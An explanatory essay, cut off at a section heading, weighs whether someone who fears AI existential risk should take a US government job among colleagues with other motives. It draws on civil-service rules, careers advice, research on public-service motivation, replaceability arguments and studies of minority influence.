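# Taking a Government Job to Reduce Existential Risk from AI When Most Applicants Have Other Motives

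## What is the choice, and which government jobs does it concern?

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity take government jobs in the hope of making this less likely. Most of their colleagues applied for other reasons, such as public service, a secure career, loyalty to a party, or interest in a field of policy. Careers advisers from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it, have recommended this route since at least 2019. People who share the fear disagree about whether it works, and others ask whether anyone should hold a public post for this reason.

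Leah, an invented example, is an American with a new master's degree in machine learning. The US Department of Commerce has offered her a permanent job as an analyst on export controls for AI chips. If she accepts, she will be a risk-motivated official, meaning someone who takes a government job mainly to reduce existential risk. Her interview panel asked about China and whether she could write a clear memo, but nobody raised existential risk.

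An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that kills a million people does not meet the definition if the survivors can rebuild. With AI, one of the two usual worries is that people lose control of a system. Developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their goals, so a system may come to pursue something its makers never intended. If it can also plan and outperform people at most tasks, people might be unable to take control back. The other worry is that people stay in control and use the system for something terrible, such as designing a pathogen. Specialists disagree widely about how likely either is. Leah has no firm number, but she thinks the chance is large enough that lowering it slightly would justify a career.

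Government jobs are relevant because governments have powers over AI developers that no university or charity has. They can pass laws such as California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish their plans for mitigating catastrophic risks. They can restrict exports, and a bureau in Leah's department specifies which items American firms may sell abroad and where. They buy AI, above all for defence, where the state is sometimes the only customer. They also test it, and another unit of Commerce, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates what advanced models can do. Finally, they negotiate agreements with other states. These examples come from *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in November 2025 and has since updated. The guide also describes how quickly policy can change. President Biden's administration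 extended chip controls to whole categories of hardware and President Trump rolled the broad controls back in 2025, so an analyst in Leah's post could have worked on both policies.

### The kinds of post

| Post | Route in | Usual stay | Job security | Distance from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career civil servant | Open competition on merit, often with months of waiting | Many years, across changes of government | High after probation; lower for many senior policy posts since June 2026 | Far at entry, nearer with promotion |
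| Political appointee | Selection and vetting by the elected leadership | At most one administration, often less | None | Near |
| Legislative staffer | Internship, campaign work or contacts, nearly always within one party | A few years in one office | Low; tied to a lawmaker's electoral fortunes | Near to one lawmaker, or to the drafting of bills |
| Funded fellow | Competitive programme that places people in a host office | One or two years | Ends with the funding | Depends on the host |
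| Fixed-term specialist | Recruitment for a technical skill | Commonly one to four years | Ends with the contract unless renewed | Near to the evidence, further from the decision |

Leah's offer belongs in the first row. Career civil servants are permanent officials who serve presidents of either party and put laws and orders into practice. Much of a policy's effect depends on how they do this. In Leah's case, it may depend on the wording that determines whether a given chip needs a licence. Hiring is slow. From 2025, the application for many of these jobs also included an essay question about how the candidate would advance the president's policies and executive orders. Lawyers for the unions that sued said the question affected more than 70,000 postings, according to News' *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants* (2026). A federal judge blocked the question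 on 11 September 2026, finding that it probably infringed free speech. AFGE, the union that led the suit, says the personnel agency then replaced the question and told departments not to consider answers to the old one.

Reaching a senior job is the harder problem. *Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019) uses a deliberately crude model of promotion, which estimates that an employee in Washington will spend an average of 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of federal managers. Most employees in the model never reach it, while a few spend years there.

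The executive branch has roughly 4,000 political appointees, who start at a level most career staff never reach and shape the strategy that career staff carry out. The 2019 article tries to quantify the gap by dividing the discretionary federal budget, given as $1.2 trillion, by the number of people at each level. That gives an average of about $520,000 a year per federal employee and $300 million per political appointee. (The article's own table has $700,000 and $425 million, which would fit a budget nearer $1.7 trillion.) 80,000 Hours calls the method an upper bound, since an appointee and all the staff below cannot each control the same money. The method is weaker than that, because the ratio between the two figures is only the ratio of headcounts, which shows how scarce appointees are but not how much any of them decides. In any case, Leah has no party record or patron, and she is not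 being offered an appointment.

Congress is more open to someone of her age. Staff in a lawmaker's personal office cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and write more of the legislation. There are few formal entry requirements, and a strong performer may go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. However, *The US AI policy landscape* warns of weeks of 60 hours or more, low pay in junior roles, and portfolios so broad that a staffer may struggle to concentrate on any one issue. The work is also partisan, so someone who begins with one party will find it hard to work for the other, and staff for the minority party have less say over which bills move.

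Fellowships let people enter Congress or an agency without going through the ordinary hiring process. They usually provide money, training and a network. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* counts them among the best ways into policy work, though many require an advanced degree. Fellows have little formal authority, and how much they get to do depends on whether the host office trusts a newcomer who will leave in a year or two.

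Governments hire fixed-term specialists for expertise they already have. The US testing centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), need people who can run experiments on the most advanced models, and few such people want to spend thirty years working their way up the government grades. A specialist can establish that a model is dangerous, but someone else decides what to do about it and may decide to do nothing.

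In Britain, even the top official in a department is normally a permanent civil servant, whereas an American department has layers of political appointees. Ministers bring in a small number of special advisers, who leave when they do. Civil servants advise ministers and carry out their decisions, and the Civil Service Code requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality from them whichever party governs. So a British Leah might, within a few years, draft a recommendation that a minister reads. Ministers often accept such recommendations, but when they refuse, she has to implement the opposite policy just as diligently. A reshuffle can also change both the minister and the priorities before she has finished.

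### How safe is a career post?

American presidents once gave government jobs to friends and supporters. After a disappointed job-seeker shot President Garfield in 1881, Congress began to pass laws that protected federal workers from political dismissal, as Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) recounts. Under the ordinary rules, an agency needs a reason such as misconduct or poor performance to dismiss a career employee. It must follow a formal procedure, and the employee can appeal.

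Those rules no longer apply to part of the senior civil service. In 2020 Trump created a category called Schedule F for career staff in policy roles, with fewer rights against removal. Biden revoked it the next year, and Trump brought it back in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, published the final rule on 6 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026), and it took effect on 9 March. Staff were moved into the category only when an executive order of 3 June 2026, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, listed their posts.

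Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, turned the 229-page list into a dataset and counted over 4,800 positions, which about 8,000 employees hold. Commerce is among the five departments with the most positions. OPM's director told reporters that 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general federal pay scale. A new analyst ranks far below that grade, so Leah would keep the ordinary protections, though her director might not.

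OPM originally expected to move about 50,000 jobs, and the administration has not ruled out adding more. Bednar thinks the administration started with senior supervisors because their transfers are the easiest to defend in court, and that it will transfer more jobs if it wins.

The affected staff have lost the removal procedure and the right of appeal. According to OPM's *Schedule Policy/Career* page, their posts are still career posts filled on merit. The law still forbids dismissal for political affiliation, but each agency now polices its own compliance. The administration defends the change by arguing that voters elect the president, so the people who carry out his policies should answer to him. In the June order, the White House adds that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct. That is a real problem, but it hardly explains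 why the remedy should apply to policy posts in particular.

Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy, told Michigan Public that officials who can lose their jobs for reporting bad news will report less of it. He pointed to the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, an appointee without job protection, who lost his post after the agency's preliminary report contradicted the president's account of air strikes on Iran. This matters for Leah because she wants to enter government partly to report bad news. Career officials used to remain hard to dismiss even after they rose into policy work. Under the present rules, Leah may lose that protection if she is promoted far enough to influence policy.

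The courts may yet reverse this. Several groups have sued, and in August 2026 the government asked the judge in one case to dismiss it. The plaintiffs filed their opposition on 23 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* showed no ruling on the request through 29 October. The administration has also claimed a broader power under Article II of the Constitution to fire career staff regardless of the civil service statutes. Wagner (2026), in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, reported on 27 October that a federal district judge had rejected that claim. Moynihan expects the dispute over Schedule Policy/Career to reach the Supreme Court.

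Leah's own risk of being fired comes at the start, when new federal employees serve a probationary period. In 2025 the government fired large numbers of probationary employees, using form letters that blamed their performance. A judge ruled those firings unlawful that September, and an appeals court heard the government's appeal in August 2026, according to AFGE. Dismissal rules also don't keep an agency from shrinking. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, cites an estimate that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026.

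### Where the advice came from

Leah got the idea from 80,000 Hours, an organization that grew out of effective altruism and is named for the rough number of working hours in a career. In a 2019 article, it argued that a significant number of people should build expertise for US policy on the long-term effects and possible catastrophic risks of AI. In the surviving version, revised in July 2023, 80,000 Hours says it believes advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe and sees potential room for hundreds of people. It also warns of a significant chance that someone who takes this path will have little social impact. By then the president and the Senate majority leader were both giving speeches about regulating AI, and the article quotes them.

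The November 2025 guide became the organisation's main advice on the subject. It says less about whether to enter policy and much more about where, down to particular federal departments, congressional committees and state governments. *AI policy in the US government*, a shorter career review, is undated but describes the 2026 midterm elections as upcoming. It keeps the recommendation but generally advises against starting in a junior civil-service job, roughly the kind Leah has been emailed about.

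Both thoughts that keep Leah from answering the email appear in this literature. In the older article, 80,000 Hours argues that a post in the US government is unusually valuable because very few people there have relevant expertise in advanced AI. Leah applies the same reasoning to concern about extinction. She would add little to an office where ten people already worried about it, but if nobody else in hers does, a question about catastrophic misuse will get into the memo only if she puts it there.

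The newer 80,000 Hours review, by contrast, warns that most of her colleagues will not be prioritising AI safety, so she may find it difficult to keep her work on that goal. Other people will choose her assignments. Her memo will pass through four or five of them, each with a reason to cut a strange-sounding paragraph about existential risk, and no colleague nearby will argue for keeping it.

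## Why do most people apply for government jobs?

Leah is almost certainly right that her colleagues came for other reasons, if only because there are so many of them. 80,000 Hours sees room for hundreds of people, who would join about 2.3 million federal employees, according to its 2019 figures. They could make up a noticeable share of a small unit such as the US testing centre, but most officials elsewhere would never meet one. Leah still needs to know what her colleagues want, because she will depend on them to pass her memo upwards.

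### The wish to serve

One common reason for entering government is the wish to serve the public through government work, which Perry and Wise called "public service motivation" in 1990. They defined it as a "predisposition to respond to motives grounded primarily or uniquely in public institutions and organizations" (quoted in Dur and Zoutenbier, 2013, *Working for a Good Cause*). Researchers often treat it as a kind of altruism. Perry and Wise proposed that people who have more of it are more likely to take public jobs and will do them better.

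Surveys measure public service motivation by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I unselfishly contribute to my community" and combining the answers into a score. People can tell which answers sound good, so their scores may be too high. Most of the early studies also surveyed people who already had jobs, so they cannot show whether government attracts public-spirited people or makes people public-spirited. The statements also concern service in general, so someone could get the top score without ever having thought about AI.

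Holt (2018), in *For Those Who Care*, avoided the problem of timing by using a US survey that followed students from high school into work. In their final year, the students rated how important it was to them to help others in the community, correct inequalities and be active, informed citizens. Holt combined the ratings into an index and looked at where the students were working eight years later. Of the 8,180 people in his sample, 14% worked in the public sector. After he controlled for ability, family background and religion, students who scored one standard deviation higher on the index, which he counts as a large difference, were 2 percentage points more likely to work in the public sector, an increase of about a seventh.

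College students who scored higher on the same values were no more likely to graduate, but they chose social science and public affairs more often and business less often. Their scores were unrelated to choosing science or engineering, the usual training for technical posts like the ones Leah is considering.

Holt also tested more self-interested motives. An index of professional ambitions that included job stability did not predict whether students took a public job. Students who badly wanted to make money were more likely to end up in private firms and less likely to join non-profits, but about as likely as anyone else to work in government. These results give little support to the common idea that people go into government for security, although many officials may value security as much as other workers do. Holt counted the armed forces and local government as public sector, and the respondents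 were only in their mid-twenties, so few of them can have been policy analysts in Washington.

### Believing in what the government does

Dur and Zoutenbier asked whether altruism alone draws people to government jobs, or whether they must also approve of the government's mission. In their model, a public job gives a worker extra satisfaction equal to γ × β, where γ is the worker's altruism and β is how much good the worker thinks the government does. An altruist who considers the government useless (β = 0) gets no extra satisfaction from joining it. If she considers it harmful, β is negative, and the more altruistic she is, the more the job repels her.

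Dur and Zoutenbier tested this on 30,652 workers in 50 countries who answered the World Values Survey between 2005 and 2008. They measured altruism by how well respondents thought they fitted a description of someone who helps people nearby, and approval of the mission by confidence in political parties. The average worker had a 25.5% chance of being in the public sector. The chance was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for workers at the top of both scales and up to 4.1 points lower for those at the bottom of both. Workers who scored high on only one scale did not differ significantly from the average.

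The pattern was much stronger among the highly educated. On average, 42.5% of them worked for the government, and the best combination added 13.2 points. Highly educated altruists with little confidence in parties were less likely than average to work for the government.

In the full sample, the evidence that the two traits reinforce each other is weak (a one-sided p-value of 0.066), so the finding rests mainly on the educated group. Confidence in parties is also a poor measure of approval of a mission, as Dur and Zoutenbier admit, since many people distrust politicians but admire the national parks. Dur and Zoutenbier could not tell whether people had this confidence before they took the job or gained it afterward. Educated people fill policy offices, though, so if the result holds for them, Leah can expect colleagues who broadly believe in what their department does. People who think the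 government is getting AI badly wrong would more often have stayed away.

In *Public vs private sector employment*, Ng, Gossett and colleagues (2016) surveyed 143 graduate students in Botswana, some preparing for public administration and others for business. Altruism did not predict a public career, and the business students scored higher on it, with 23.3 against 20.1 on a scale from 5 to 35. Ng and colleagues suggest that government jobs in Botswana were for decades the best-paid and steadiest available, so they attracted nearly all educated people, whatever their motives. But the public administration students cared less about income and other outward rewards than the business students did, which fits awkwardly with that explanation. The sample is small and the overall statistical model was not significant (p = 0.116), so the altruism gap could be chance. The study is a reason not to assume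 that findings from rich countries hold everywhere, but it doesn't overturn them.

### An experiment with job advertisements

The surveys don't show whether ambitious people make worse public servants. In 2010 Zambia's Ministry of Health was creating a civil-service post for community health assistants, who would visit rural households and refer people to clinics. In the American Economic Association's *Finding the best person for the job* (2020), Bandiera said the ministry's research director had asked whether giving these workers a path to promotion would attract people with less sense of community.

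Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, studied his question with an experiment. They randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. In one group, the recruitment posters advertised a chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and listed the higher posts an assistant might reach. In the other, they read "Want to serve your community?" The job and the entry requirements were identical in both groups.

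The posters brought in 2,457 applications. Local panels interviewed 1,585 eligible candidates and picked two for each health post. The researchers measured prosociality, or concern for others, by asking candidates whether they expected to stay in the community and how closely they felt their interests overlapped with the community's.

| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, all interviewed | 24.8 | 23.3 |
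| Exam score, those chosen | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Aiming for a higher health post, all interviewed | 25% | 19% |
| Aiming for a higher health post, those chosen | 36% | 25% |
| Prosociality, all interviewed | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Prosociality, those chosen | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted more able and more ambitious candidates. They were slightly less prosocial on average, though a gap that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The gap disappeared among the people the panels chose.

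Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to the candidates' other options. A person with excellent exam results can earn more elsewhere than a weak candidate can, but the health job pays both the same, so she will apply only if she cares about the work. A weak candidate has fewer alternatives, so the prospect of promotion may be reason enough to apply. Career benefits can therefore attract less caring people at the bottom of the applicant pool, while those at the top remain both able and caring. The Zambian panels gave the most weight to ability, so they hired from the top.

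Before starting work, all the recruits trained together for a year and heard the same facts about promotion. When the researchers later asked them to divide 50 beans among the possible benefits of the job, the two groups' answers no longer differed. Any difference in performance should therefore have come from who had applied, not from what they had been promised.

Over the next 18 months, the workers recruited with the community poster made an average of 319 household visits each. Those recruited with the career poster made about 94 more, or 29%, while working similar hours. The workers reported their own visits by text message, but the reports matched clinic records and a household survey fairly well. In the areas served by the career recruits, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. Exam scores and the other traits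 the researchers could measure accounted for less than half of the difference in visits.

This is good evidence that a wish to get ahead doesn't have to undermine public service. It is weaker evidence about Leah's office, because the ministry knew what it wanted and could count it. A health assistant who hoped for promotion had a strong reason to visit more households. Nobody can count the disasters that a memo on chip exports prevents, so an ambitious analyst will work towards whatever her director notices.

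The argument about alternatives may carry over better. A good machine-learning engineer gives up a lot of money to work for the government, which suggests that those who do care about something in the job. That could be national defence or interesting science. It could also be the chance of a better-paid job later, in which case accepting lower pay now is only weak evidence that they care about the work itself.

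### Why an agency may attract its opponents

The Zambian panels could interview candidates and compare them. Prendergast (2004), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, considers an agency that cannot see what its applicants care about and hires at random from those who apply. His model predicts that such an agency may fill up with the people its principal likes most and the people its principal likes least. (The principal is the economist's term for whoever the official works for.)

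Suppose a welfare office wants its caseworkers to investigate claims carefully, and its clients benefit when they do. The office cannot observe effort directly, so it checks some of the files, and caseworkers keep their wage only if a check shows that they got the case right. Careful workers therefore expect to earn more than careless ones, but careful work is tiring.

An applicant in this model cares about the clients whether or not she takes the job. If she doesn't take it, someone else will handle the cases, so she compares what she would do with what the average recruit would do. The variable v is how much she cares about the clients. As an illustration, expected pay might be worth 3 to a careful worker and 2 to a careless one, while the effort of careful work lowers her payoff by 7. Clients might do 1 unit better with a careful worker than with the average recruit, and 1 unit worse with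 a careless one. Compared with staying away, taking the job and working carefully is then worth 3 − 7 + v, or v − 4, and taking it and working carelessly is worth 2 − v.

| Concern for clients (v) | Working carefully (v − 4) | Being careless (2 − v) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, devoted | 2 | −4 | Applies, works carefully |
| 3, mildly concerned | −1 | −1 | Stays away |
| 0, indifferent | −4 | 2 | Applies, is careless |
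| −3, hostile | −7 | 5 | Applies, is careless |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern comes from Prendergast. The devoted applicant accepts a job whose wage doesn't make up for the effort, because the clients will be better off with her than with someone else. The hostile applicant gets the wage and also enjoys harming the clients. The mildly concerned applicant does badly whether or not she works hard, since she doesn't care enough to find the effort worthwhile but would feel too bad about neglecting the clients to just collect the wage.

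This happens only if the wage is too low to attract people who are mildly concerned. If it is high enough, they apply too and the staff become a random sample of the workforce. Applicants must also hold strong and differing views about the work and expect to have discretion, meaning room to choose among actions that the rules and their superiors allow. Prendergast thinks the model suits police officers, immigration officials and child-protection workers. It would not suit an office that issues driving licences, where staff mostly stamp forms and few people have strong feelings about the outcome.

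The model also assumes that people judge a job only by its results. This implies that pacifists should want to join the army in wartime, because a pacifist would kill fewer people than the soldier they replaced. Prendergast raises this example himself and concedes that the argument fails for anyone who minds taking part. He offers no data on who applies, so his result is best read as a warning about what can happen when an agency cannot tell its applicants apart.

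Dur and Zoutenbier predict something different because they assume that workers have little discretion. Someone who dislikes the government's mission has no reason to join if she cannot change it, but she might join if she could. Leah would have little freedom in her first year, so opponents of her office's policy would have little to gain from a job like hers. A post with real power over individual export licences would be more tempting, both to people who think chip controls prevent a catastrophe and to people who think the controls are ruining American industry.

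The principal's preference among these can change overnight. Leah might join under a president who wants strict controls and be the recruit he hoped for. If his successor wants to loosen them, she could become the kind of official Prendergast's principal likes least, even though her views haven't changed.

### Different motives, same policy

None of this makes the other motives bad. The analyst at the desk next to Leah's might have taken the job because he worries about the Chinese military. He has no view on extinction and finds the subject slightly embarrassing. When the office has to decide whether a powerful chip should need an export licence, they both say yes, he because he doesn't want it in a weapons programme and she because she fears what someone might train with it. Either of them would draft the same licensing rule, so they can write it together.

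They may disagree on the next question. If the department considers requiring American developers to test their models before release, he may object that the delay would help China, while Leah thinks an untested American model could be just as dangerous as a Chinese one. A third analyst, who mainly wants a promotion, may support whichever side the director is on. Leah needs to know which policy is being discussed, as well as why her colleagues joined, to predict what they will do.

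The same distinction applies to Leah. Her fear of extinction does not make her right about chips, and a colleague with ordinary motives and ten years of experience may know that the rule she favours is easy to evade. The distinction also affects her estimate of replaceability, the degree to which the next-best candidate would have done the same things in the job. That candidate could write the same memo for quite different reasons.

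Leah could judge this better if she knew how officials rate the severe risks from AI, but there is little evidence. It is hard to find good public surveys from 2025 or 2026 on how likely federal officials or congressional staff think a loss of control or an AI-enabled catastrophe is. The motivation studies don't help, because their questions were about neighbours, inequality and political parties.

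Public positions are a poor guide to people's private motives and concerns. A legislator may vote for a law like SB 53 because she fears a catastrophe, because she distrusts large companies or because her party supports it. An official who is privately worried may say nothing if his superiors find the subject strange. Leah's interviewers never mentioned extinction, but they may have thought it odd to raise with someone applying to work on export licences.

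## What is gained by being one of the few who care about existential risk?

If Leah turns down the export-control job, the Commerce Department will probably hire someone else, who will read the same licence applications and write most of the same memos. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't. That difference is small if the runner-up worries about extinction as much as she does, but larger if the runner-up has never thought about it and would leave out things that Leah would put in.

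### The argument that someone else would do it

*Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours article, applies this idea to careers that people usually consider ethical. Such careers attract strong applicants, so the second-best applicant will probably do the job almost as well as the best. The article makes an exception for people with special talents, whom it compares to a paramedic at a car crash, but adds that most people aren't in that position.

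In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) describes Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. If she didn't take the job, the charity would hire someone who would save nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found 80,000 Hours, concludes that Sophie would do more good by taking a lucrative job and donating two-thirds of her salary, because the person who would otherwise have filled that job would probably have donated very little.

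So Sophie achieves far more by wanting something her replacement doesn't than by being slightly better at the job. MacAskill extends the point to an engineering job at a petrochemical company. He supposes that Sophie cares about the harm from emissions and the typical engineer there doesn't, so her work might lead to lower emissions. Leah hopes to do something similar with export licences.

As with Prendergast's pacifist, a calculation like this doesn't settle whether someone who objects to the work should take the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who is morally opposed to chemical weapons and hears that if he refuses a job at a factory making them, someone far more zealous will take it. Fewer weapons would be made if George accepted, but Williams thinks George's convictions give him a strong reason to refuse, and MacAskill grants this. Leah doesn't object to export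 controls, but someone who found military AI abhorrent would be in George's position if offered a job in a weapons programme.

### How replaceable are people, really?

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn objects that effective altruists had come to use replaceability arguments far too freely, above all to excuse working in harmful industries. He points out that some employers, such as the trading firm Jane Street, hire every qualified person they can find, so a new recruit doesn't take a job away from anyone. He also thinks hiring is so opaque that outsiders can rarely work out what would have happened without a given person.

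Kuhn's remaining objection comes from basic economics. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) considers how many extra jobs of a certain kind are created, on average, when one more person offers to do that work. In the simplest model, the newcomer pushes wages down slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave. The number of extra jobs is then e_d / (e_s + e_d), where e_d measures how strongly hiring responds to wages and e_s measures how strongly the supply of workers does. If the two are equal, one newcomer adds half a job. Benjamin Todd, another founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 in a comment under Kuhn's post.

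Leah's office probably falls below that range. It has a fixed staff budget and a pay scale it didn't choose, so it can't create a second post just because two good people applied. The US testing centre may be different. If only one applicant can run its experiments, the post may stay vacant unless the centre hires that person.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, also commenting under Kuhn's post, agreed that many uses of the argument made people's analysis worse. But he doubted that the opacity of hiring supports Kuhn's position. When nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise, he saw no particular reason to assume that taking a job adds one whole worker to the field, and he would start from the ordinary economic estimate instead.

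80,000 Hours later backed away from its early position. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that the replaceability argument proves only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and half of a large benefit is still large. The employer might find nobody else at that salary, or the first choice might be much better than the second, as organisations often report. 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple version of the argument, which may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations. It suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire the person they wanted. Leah could ask her hiring manager this, and might learn whether there is a runner-up.

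### When the runner-up wants the same things

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone with a career in policy, deals with the less promising case. It starts with jobs that nobody else can or will do. A machine learning expert willing to work for a government may fill a position that would otherwise stay vacant. Someone who already had a security clearance when Covid-19 arrived could do urgent work while others waited for theirs. Unpopular jobs with high turnover also qualify, although the author advises readers to find out why nobody wants such a job before accepting it.

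Otherwise, the successful applicant has to do the job better than the runner-up would have. A small advantage in skill sometimes has a large effect, as when a donor gives $1 million to a good fundraiser but would have given nothing to a slightly worse one. A recruit can also have ideas that like-minded colleagues would welcome but haven't thought of, such as adding bioterrorism and laboratory leaks to a strategy for preventing pandemics. A civil servant commenting on the post expected their most impactful job to be one they created themselves, after working in a policy area long enough to persuade others that it needed doing.

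All of these depend on skill, timing or initiative, because the post deliberately leaves out differences in values. The author says it applies best to charity staff and to civil servants doing uncontroversially good work, like public health. It doesn't cover fields such as party politics, where the next-best candidate may want something quite different. AI policy is closer to party politics in this respect. Even if Leah is no better at writing memos than the runner-up, she may change what the memos recommend.

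### Counting the decisions she would change

A simple formula allows a comparison of the two cases:

decisions changed per year = n × (a − b) × r

Here n is the number of decisions each year in which Leah's office could take a safer or a riskier option. The chance that Leah presses for the safer one is a, and the chance that the runner-up would have is b. Pressing could mean adding a paragraph to a memo or objecting in a meeting. The last term, r, is the chance that pressing changes the result.

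To illustrate with invented numbers, let n = 5, a = 0.8 and r = 0.04. A runner-up with no interest in extinction might press for the safer option one time in ten, so b = 0.1. Leah then changes 5 × 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.14 decisions a year, or about one every seven years. If the runner-up shares her concern and b = 0.7, the same work by Leah changes 5 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.02 decisions a year, or one every fifty years, which is longer than a career.

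The runner-up's motives matter only through b, which can differ from one decision to the next. Suppose the runner-up, like the analyst at the next desk, agrees with Leah about chip controls but not about testing American models. If three of the five decisions are about chips (b = 0.7) and two are about testing (b = 0.1), the same invented values give a total of 0.012 + 0.056 = 0.068. More than four-fifths of Leah's effect comes from the two testing decisions, on which they disagree. Even if she were the only person in the building who fears extinction, she could still change little if her office seldom deals with questions like testing.

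An empty post also lowers b, since nobody would be there to press for anything. If the testing centre had a like-minded runner-up who was only 50% likely to accept, b would average 0.35, and the illustrative total would rise from 0.02 to 0.09. A specialist can therefore matter a good deal even in a unit full of people who agree with her, because her post might otherwise stay empty.

The formula treats every changed decision as a success, which assumes that the option Leah favours is always safer. If she is wrong 30% of the time, and changing a decision for the worse does as much harm as changing one for the better does good, the 0.14 falls to a net 0.056. A runner-up who shared her views would have made most of the same mistakes, but an indifferent one would not, so being rare increases both the good and the harm Leah can do.

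### Does a lone voice carry less weight?

So far r has been the same whoever Leah's colleagues are, but an official with no allies may find it harder to change anything. The gap between a and b is 0.7 when the runner-up is indifferent and 0.1 when he is like-minded. Being rare is therefore still an advantage unless r among indifferent colleagues is less than one-seventh of its value in a like-minded team, or about 0.006 with these invented numbers.

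| Illustrative case | a | b | r | Decisions changed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded team and runner-up | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Lone voice, r unchanged | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Lone voice, r halved | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Lone voice, r cut to one-seventh | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0057 | 0.02 |
| Lone voice, r halved, Leah speaks up less | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Nobody seems to have measured this ratio in a government office, but psychologists have studied how small minorities influence groups. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reviews the work that Serge Moscovici began in the late 1960s. He and his colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six people, two of whom were actors told to call the slides green. When the actors did so every time, the other four said "green" in 8.42% of their answers, against 0.25% in a control group.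 When the actors said "green" only two-thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25%, which did not differ significantly from the control group.

A 1976 follow-up allows a rough test of the one-seventh condition because it compared groups of six containing two actors with groups of six containing four. Two consistent actors produced 10.07% green answers and four produced 40.16%, while people answering without influence gave 1.22%. With that baseline subtracted, the minority had a bit under a quarter of the majority's influence, comfortably more than one-seventh. The inconsistent minority had no visible influence, so Leah would fail the test if she raised her concern in one meeting and dropped it in the next.

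These minorities had two members, however, and Leah would be alone. In a later experiment by Moscovici and Personnaz, one actor faced one participant and had almost no effect on what the participant said aloud. The participants also risked nothing by agreeing that a slide looked green, whereas a director who adopts Leah's view may have to defend it to an under secretary.

### How much does each extra voice add?

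In *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, Latane and Wolf (1981) argue that majorities and minorities exert influence in the same way and differ only in how much they exert. In their theory, influence depends on how strong the people exerting it are (their status or ability, for instance), how close they are to the person they want to influence, and how many of them there are. Each additional person adds less than the one before. They write this as I = sN^t, where I is the total influence, N is the number of people, s is the effect of one person, and t is less than one.

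Several experiments fit the equation. When Gerard and colleagues had between one and seven actors give wrong answers in front of high-school students, conformity started at 14% with one actor and grew roughly as the square root of the number of actors. Latané and Davis asked 1,008 people on a university campus to answer questions about local newspapers by signing under "yes" or "no" on sheets that already carried other signatures. With one earlier signature, 20% of those who would otherwise have signed in the opposite column switched. The effect grew with more signatures, up to the maximum of twelve, but no later signature added as much as the first. The signature study is closer to commenting on a draft than the slide experiments are, because the earlier signers were absent strangers.

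If offices followed the square-root curve, Leah wouldn't need to worry about being alone, because one voice would have one-seventh of the influence of forty-nine. r should measure only what Leah adds. As the first person to press the issue, she adds 1 unit. As the fourth, she adds √4 − √3, or 0.27, because her three allies already supply about 1.73 of the team's 2 units. On this curve, r is higher for a lone voice than for a member of a team, which makes rarity worth even more than the first example suggested.

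There are two reasons to doubt that newcomers can influence an office so easily. In Solomon Asch's experiments, students had to say which of three lines matched another after hearing other people give an obviously wrong answer. One or two people giving that answer had very little effect, but three had a great deal. Latane and Wolf suggest that the students trusted their eyes enough that none gave way without considerable pressure. Officials with long experience may trust their judgement in the same way. A study by Nemeth and colleagues, which placed one to four actors among six ordinary participants, also found three significantly more influential than one or two. Four did not differ clearly from any other number. But the participants answered aloud, so each one who was persuaded added to the minority that the rest could hear.

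The other reason is that a decision is usually yes or no. Davis and Latané gave people lists of one-word descriptions of a stranger and asked how much they would expect to like him, on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants roughly subtracted the smaller influence from the larger. On the fitted curve, eight favourable descriptions raised the rating by about 60 points and one unfavourable description lowered it by about 22, so the overall impression stayed positive. Similarly, a director who hears eight analysts favour a licence and Leah oppose it may become less sure but still grant it. Her objection changes the result only if the director was already close to refusing.

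### What makes a dissenter easier to hear, or to ignore

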